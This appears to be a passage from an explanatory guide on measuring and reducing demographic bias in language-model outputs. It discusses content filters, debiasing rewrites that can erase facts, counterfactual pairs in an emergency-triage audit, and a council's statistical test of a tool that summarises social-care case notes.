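Still, the systems made mistakes. They flagged a film review that praised a lesbian character and an African American drag queen, though the study's two annotators would have kept it. In a sample of 500 sentences, the annotators would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed about them, so this isn't a general error rate. The filters also missed a lot. MD-Judge flagged as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that had passed all four training filters. A list of forbidden words can therefore remove harmless mentions of a group and still let demeaning text through.

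Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the target group now use for themselves, often with affection, are even harder to moderate. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) is the most recent audit of how language models moderate them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that communities differ in their attitudes to such words and that automated moderation doesn't capture these differences. Any fixed rule will therefore suit some communities better than others.

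### Replacing the words that demean

Rewriting a text can erase as much as blocking it. Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues (2023), in *Queer People are People First*, had GPT-3.5 continue about 200 short biographies after telling it that the subject was, for example, a straight man or a lesbian woman. They scored the results for regard, a classifier's estimate of how favourably a text presents someone. Continuations about gay men scored 0.31 lower than those with no stated orientation, and those about lesbian women scored 0.27 lower.

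The researchers then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision, to find the words that lowered the score. They asked the model to explain why these words lowered it, and then to rewrite the sentence without them. The gaps shrank to 0.15 for gay men and 0.06 for lesbian women. When they simply asked the model to improve the person's standing, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.16.

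Dhingra and colleagues aimed to raise the score while still acknowledging what queer people had suffered, but their own example fails to acknowledge it. The original described an artist who was openly gay when homosexuality was "heavily stigmatized and criminalized". In the rewrite, he was true to himself "despite the societal norms of the time", so a reader no longer learns that being gay was a crime. His "homoerotic" art became art with "beautiful and intimate moments", and "gay" became "same-sex attraction". The researchers acknowledge that their classifier sometimes treats the word "gay" itself as a sign of low regard.

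When the model was told that the businessman in one biography was gay, it added that he had faced discrimination. Nothing in the biography supported this, so the right edit was to delete the claim rather than soften it. If the source does describe persecution, the right choice is to leave the wording unchanged.

Similar rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning. In *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) trained a small model to remove bias while keeping the original message. The model changed "Women just aren't good at science" to say that women may face challenges in science but have made significant contributions. Human raters gave this rewrite 4.9 out of 5 for keeping the content, although it nearly contradicts the original. In one of the training examples, a statement that migrants send most of their earnings home became "Migrants contribute to economic diversity." This removes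 the claim about where the money goes, which an editor could and should check against figures.

Replacing a contemptuous word works well when the contempt is the narrator's own and a neutral term states the same fact, such as changing "noncompliant" to "hasn't taken his medication as prescribed" in a medical summary. It works badly for quotations, disputed claims and accounts of what one person did to another.

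### Swapping or hiding the group

Another kind of rewriting changes only the group a text mentions. Meta's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) describes a program called a perturber, which takes a text, a word to change and a target group, then changes that word and any others that refer to the same person. From "Women like to shop" it can produce "Men like to shop" and "Nonbinary people like to shop". Meta intended these variants for fairness tests and for training data, where they would link shopping with people of all genders.

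A perturber is also useful for fiction, where it can vary the characters across many stories. It should never edit a text about a real person, because a version of the hospital article in which Ngozi Eze was a man would be false. Some sentences shouldn't change even in training data. For example, swapping the sexes in a sentence about who is subject to the US military draft would teach the model an error.

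Sometimes it is better for the reader not to know a person's group. In *Detect and Perturb*, He, Majumder and McAuley (2021) tried to hide applicants' gender or nationality in reference letters for a graduate programme. Replacing "he" and "she" with "they" only reduced a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender from 92% to 74%, because letters also describe men and women with different adjectives.

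Their method finds the words that the classifier relies on most, removes them and has a language model fill the gaps. While the model writes, the program steers it towards text that leaves the classifier undecided. For two genders, it tries to minimise

−½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to one gender. The value is 1.20 if the classifier is 90% sure and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at *p* = 0.5. After rewriting, the classifier guessed gender correctly 52% of the time, close to chance. For nationality, with four categories, its accuracy fell from 75% to 52%, still well above chance.

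The rewriting also changed the letters' content. In one, "this lovely girl really popular in classroom" became "this young student really shine in classroom", which is a different kind of praise. To check the content, He and colleagues predicted admission decisions from the letters before and after rewriting, and the accuracy was almost the same, about 63%. A predictor that is wrong so often could easily miss a change that mattered to one applicant. He and colleagues recommend that a person, such as the letter's author or a neutral third party, check the output.

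| Method | Where it serves the reader | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Replace demeaning words | The narrator's own wording, when a neutral term states the same fact | Quotations and accounts of mistreatment |
| Swap the group | Training data, tests and fiction | Anything about a real person |
| Hide the group | Admissions, hiring and lending decisions | News, biography and any case where the group explains what happened |

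### A routine for editing after generation

These failures all occurred because the program rewrote a passage to improve one score and had no instructions about which parts to keep. A safer routine specifies those parts before any editing starts.

Take an invented example. In an interview, Walter Greene, a Black gay man from Chicago, says, "Police arrested me in 1961 for dancing with a man. I wasn't hiding no more after that." An AI system drafts this for a local history website:

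> Walter Greene, a gay man from Chicago, faced challenges because of the norms of the time. "I wasn't hiding anymore after that," he says.

1. Mark the protected facts in the source. Here they are Greene's name, the words "Black" and "gay", his city, his exact words in any quotation, and the arrest, including who made it, when and why. Doing this first stops a later filter from treating "gay" as a problem.

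2. Detect the problems by comparing the draft with the source and the list. "Inspiring" is praise without support. "Faced challenges" hides an arrest, "anymore" corrects Greene's English inside quotation marks, and "Black" is missing. A toxicity filter would find none of these. It can still help to find insults, but a high score is a reason to look at a phrase, not to change it.

3. Edit only the spans with problems and lock the rest. If a model rewrites the whole passage, it may lose something that the first draft got right. The result might be: "Police arrested Walter Greene, a Black gay man from Chicago, in 1961 for dancing with a man. 'I wasn't hiding no more after that,' he says."

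4. Compare the versions before and after. Every protected fact should be there, every claim should have support in the source, and nothing outside the edited spans should have changed. A general score for tone can't replace this check, because the word "arrested" may well make the accurate version score worse than the draft. If the edit fails, the program can try again or pass both versions to a person.

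When the tool edits a user's own writing, that writing is the source, and the user decides what to protect. For the email from Delhi, the tool could ask once whether to keep expressions like "do the needful" and remember the answer.

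## Testing a finished system

In the US and UK, Rickman notes, care staff already use language models to condense long case notes. Some records go back decades, and people have come to avoidable harm because workers didn't know what was in them. Suppose a council wants to buy a tool that summarises such notes, and its files include this invented one:

> Mrs Amina Yusuf, 79, Somali-born, lives alone. Speaks Somali, needs interpreter. Fell twice in March, can't manage stairs. Daughter visits Sundays.

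A sound summary could read, "Mrs Yusuf, 79, lives alone, has fallen twice and can't manage stairs. She needs a Somali interpreter. Her daughter visits on Sundays." If the summary left out the interpreter, she would get a care worker who couldn't talk to her. Replacing the daughter's weekly visit with "a close-knit family to care for her" would introduce a stereotype, and Mrs Yusuf might lose hours of paid care.

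### Why one score isn't enough

The council needs a separate score for each fault. "Facts kept" is the share of needed demographic facts that the summary states correctly. Staff list the needed facts before anyone runs the tool, so that its output can't influence the list. The list includes Mrs Yusuf's language but may not include her birthplace. "Stereotypes added" is the share of summaries that add a stereotype about the client.

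Suppose a tool deletes every mention of identity and makes no other mistake. It adds no stereotypes, so it scores 100% on that test. If one in ten facts in each note is demographic, the tool also keeps 90% of all the facts. The two scores average 95%, even though the tool has removed every mention of an interpreter. The council should therefore count demographic facts separately and set a limit for each score, much as DiffAware and CtxtAware separate missed distinctions from invented ones.

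### Building the pairs

To compare groups, the council can write a counterfactual pair. Mrs Amina Yusuf becomes Mrs Anna Kowalska, who was born in Poland, speaks Polish and needs an interpreter. The falls, the stairs and the daughter stay the same. Both versions include a language need, so a tester can count how often the tool omits it in each.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, shows what can go wrong with such pairs. The researchers took 9,368 patient descriptions from a Boston hospital's records and gave each patient an invented first name. Five models rated the patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then rated them again after the researchers swapped the gender and the name.

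The researchers left 22 cases unpaired because the complaint involved pregnancy or an organ that only one sex has. This rule misses other cases where sex can matter. Abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency, so a model that rates her as more urgent than a man with the same pain could be right. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) describes a safer approach, in which graders judged whether the answers to each pair should differ. They decided that the answers should not differ for 91% of the pairs.

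The council can make the same judgement before it runs the tool. If Mrs Yusuf had asked for a woman to help her wash, changing Mrs Yusuf to a man would also change the need. Cases like this belong in a separate set, where the tester checks that the tool keeps the difference.

Names and labels also need separate tests, because a combined swap can't show which of them the model reacted to. When Young and Matthews swapped both, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. When they changed only the gender words, the ratio was 1.57, so those words alone were enough to put women at a disadvantage. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, had no consistent effect.

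For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34 when both the name and the gender words were swapped, and 1.00 when only the gender words were. The researchers conclude that the model's bias comes from the combination of name and gender. But they ran the separate Gemini tests through a different online service from the main test, which may have affected the ratings.

The council could test the effect of the name by changing "Mrs Yusuf" to "Mrs Kowalska" in notes that don't mention birthplace or language. To test the birthplace label, it could call the client "Mrs M." and change only "Somali-born" to "Polish-born".

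### What changes when nothing has changed

A model's answer to the same question can change between runs, even at temperature 0. Young and Matthews sent 500 descriptions to Gemini twice, and 2 of the 499 usable pairs of ratings differed. They didn't run this check on the other four models.

In another test, they removed the name, age and gender from each description, which made the two versions in each pair identical. Any remaining difference between the ratings must come from the model's own variability.

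| Model | Ratings that changed when name and gender were swapped | Ratings that changed between identical texts | Women rated less urgent for each man, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The paper concludes that all five models react to gender more than random variation can explain. The third column casts doubt on this for the last three models, whose ratings changed about as often, or more often, when the texts were identical. The comparison is rough because a case may be harder to rate without the patient's age.

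The evidence that DeepSeek is biased against women is still convincing. Random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. For DeepSeek, the ratio of the two was 1.00 when the texts were identical and 2.15 after the swap. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. A tester should therefore record the direction of the changes as well as their number.

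The common check of comparing outcomes between groups would have missed this bias. Among patients with the same DeepSeek rating, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore demographics didn't reliably reduce the bias. It left DeepSeek's ratio at 2.12 and raised the share of changed ratings in GPT-4.1-Nano from 9.9% to 38.1%. The descriptions omit much of what a triage nurse sees, so these figures don't measure harm to real patients.

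People are inconsistent too, so a human comparison helps. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors and five models whether patients needed a visit, a test or only care at home. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the account more colourful or more hesitant. In cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after the change, the doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while the models' fell by between 1.3 and 14.2. Selecting cases where the doctors were consistent favours the doctors, so the true gap may be smaller.

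No doctor saw two versions of the same case. The council should follow that rule with its own raters and also run some unchanged notes through the tool twice.

### Searching for patterns nobody predicted

Pairs test a contrast that somebody has thought of. An association score can search a large batch of summaries for others. Hao and colleagues suggest normalised pointwise mutual information, or nPMI, which shows whether a word *w* and a group *c* occur together more often than chance would predict:

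nPMI = ln[*P*(*w*, *c*)/(*P*(*w*)*P*(*c*))] / −ln *P*(*w*, *c*)

*P*(*w*, *c*) is the share of texts that contain both. The score is −1 if the two never occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

Suppose the council tries an early version of the tool on 1,000 notes, 200 of them about Somali clients. The statement that relatives will provide care appears in 100 of the summaries, 50 of them about Somali clients. If the statement were unrelated to whether the client is Somali, we would expect 20. The ratio inside the logarithm is 50/20, or 2.5, which is the lift used in StereoTales. The score is ln 2.5 divided by −ln 0.05, or 0.92/3.00, which is 0.31.

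This could reflect the clients' lives, so the council does the same calculation for the original notes. Of those, 80 mention care by relatives, and 20 of these are about Somali clients, where we would expect 16. The score is only 0.06. At least 30 summaries of Somali clients must therefore mention care by relatives that isn't in the notes, and staff can now look for those summaries.

Dividing by −ln *P*(*w*, *c*) lowers the scores of rare combinations, which can otherwise be very high. Le Jeune and colleagues found a lift of 116.7 between being a child and being asexual in one model's stories. A lift that high is possible only if fewer than 1% of the characters were asexual.

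### How many notes to test

Suppose the tool really loses the interpreter in 5% of summaries for Polish clients and 8% for Somali clients. Testers commonly aim for 80% power, which means detecting a real difference of this size four times in five. They also commonly use 5% significance, which means a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. For these settings, the number of texts needed in each group is

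*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92)/(0.08 − 0.05)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the chosen significance level and power. The result is 7.84 × 0.1211/0.0009, or about 1,055 texts per group. With only 100 per group, the loss for Somali clients would have to reach about 17% for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. A small test can therefore miss a difference and make a tool look fair.

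The formula assumes that the two groups' texts are unrelated. Paired texts can require a smaller sample because some notes are hard to summarise in either version. For example, about 430 pairs would be enough if the tool omitted the interpreter from both versions of 4% of notes, from only the Polish version of 1% and from only the Somali version of 4%. The council can't know these figures in advance, so 1,055 pairs is a cautious choice. Each pair should come from a different note, since rewording 100 notes ten times each would provide much less information.

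### Who judges the summaries

Checking whether a summary mentions an interpreter takes much less judgement than deciding whether it "erases" someone. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, agreement between raters on erasure was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This low agreement is another reason to list the needed facts in advance.

Stereotypes are harder to reduce to a checklist. For StereoTales, Le Jeune and colleagues had 247 UK raters judge 50 associations each, with about eight ratings per association. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and said separately whether the pattern was common in real life. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

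The 23 models then answered the same questions about the associations. Their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. The models underrated harm when an association involved income, education, religion, age or immigration, and slightly overrated it for gender. The average gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but the pattern was similar across models from different companies. Education and income were also among the attributes for which the models produced the most harmful associations, so a model is a poor check on its own output for those attributes.

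The models agreed with the panel on whether an association was harmful in 77% of cases. Only about 15% of the associations were harmful by the panel's standard, so a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed about 85% of the time, and even the best models did no better than that.

The panel has limits too, because people inside and outside a group often disagree about what is harmful. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to see harm that members didn't in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw.

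Members of a group also disagree, so *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* warns against treating them as a bloc. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that disagreement about harm depends partly on who the raters are and what kind of harm they are judging, information that a majority vote discards.

### When a model is the judge

Automated judges are cheap enough to run on every summary, but the evidence for their reliability is mixed. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two of its authors labelled 150 answers, and GPT-5.4-mini's labels agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with each other. But two colleagues on one project may share a view of what a stereotype is. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between people and an automated judge. Its annotators accepted many of the disputed labels after reading the judge's reasons, which may have pointed out something they had missed or may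 just have been persuasive. The council's raters should therefore decide before they see the judge's answer.

Agreement among several automated judges is only weak evidence that their ratings are right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that automated judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, which can hide a real dispute. They may also apply different standards to different groups. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models, especially Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1, labelled comments hateful more readily when the comments targeted some groups than others.

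Typos and abbreviations in case notes written by busy staff pose a further problem. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a text and a loaded question about two people, such as who lacked stamina. The models had to say whether the text supported one of them as the answer, or neither. After the researchers added typos, Llama-3.1-8B switched from "neither" to naming a person 240 times, and from a person to "neither" only twice. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 30 and 24, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers didn't check whether the named person was the one a stereotype would suggest, so the study is better evidence of unstable judgement than of prejudice. Still, the council should test its judge on real, messy notes.

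Two care workers can check the needed facts while a mixed panel looks for stereotypes. The panel should include several people from each group described, and the council should report ratings from members of the group described separately from those of other panelists. An automated judge can sort the remaining summaries once its ratings agree well with the panel's on a sample. The council should check that agreement for each group and count the problems the judge missed.

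### The council's results

After the early trial, the supplier instructed the tool to mention care by relatives only when the notes record it. The council is now testing the new version on 1,055 fresh notes. Each note includes a language need and has a Polish and a Somali version. The council set both rules before seeing any results.

| Fault | Rule | Polish version | Somali version | Result | Decision |
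|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a stereotype | Below 2% in each version, allowing for chance | 9 (0.9%) | 11 (1.0%) | Pass | Keep the new instruction about relatives |
| Loses the interpreter | No reliable difference between versions | 53 (5.0%) | 84 (8.0%) | Fail | Don't release the tool; copy language needs into a fixed field and test again |

The stereotype result passes because even the upper end of the 95% range for the Somali version is about 1.9%. The interpreter result fails because the gap is 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 5.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging the two scores would have given 96% and hidden the failure.

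For the next test, the council adds a limit of 2% on how often the tool can leave out the interpreter in each version, because a tool that did so in 8% of both versions would close the gap between the groups but serve both badly. A fixed field should make the limit achievable, since a program can copy the language directly from the client's record, whether or not the model would have included it.

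The next test needs new notes, since the supplier may have adjusted the tool to suit the old ones. It should also measure both faults again, because fixing one can worsen the other. Even a full pass would cover only these two groups, so the council would need to test further pairs before relying on the tool for other clients, such as Deaf people who use sign language.
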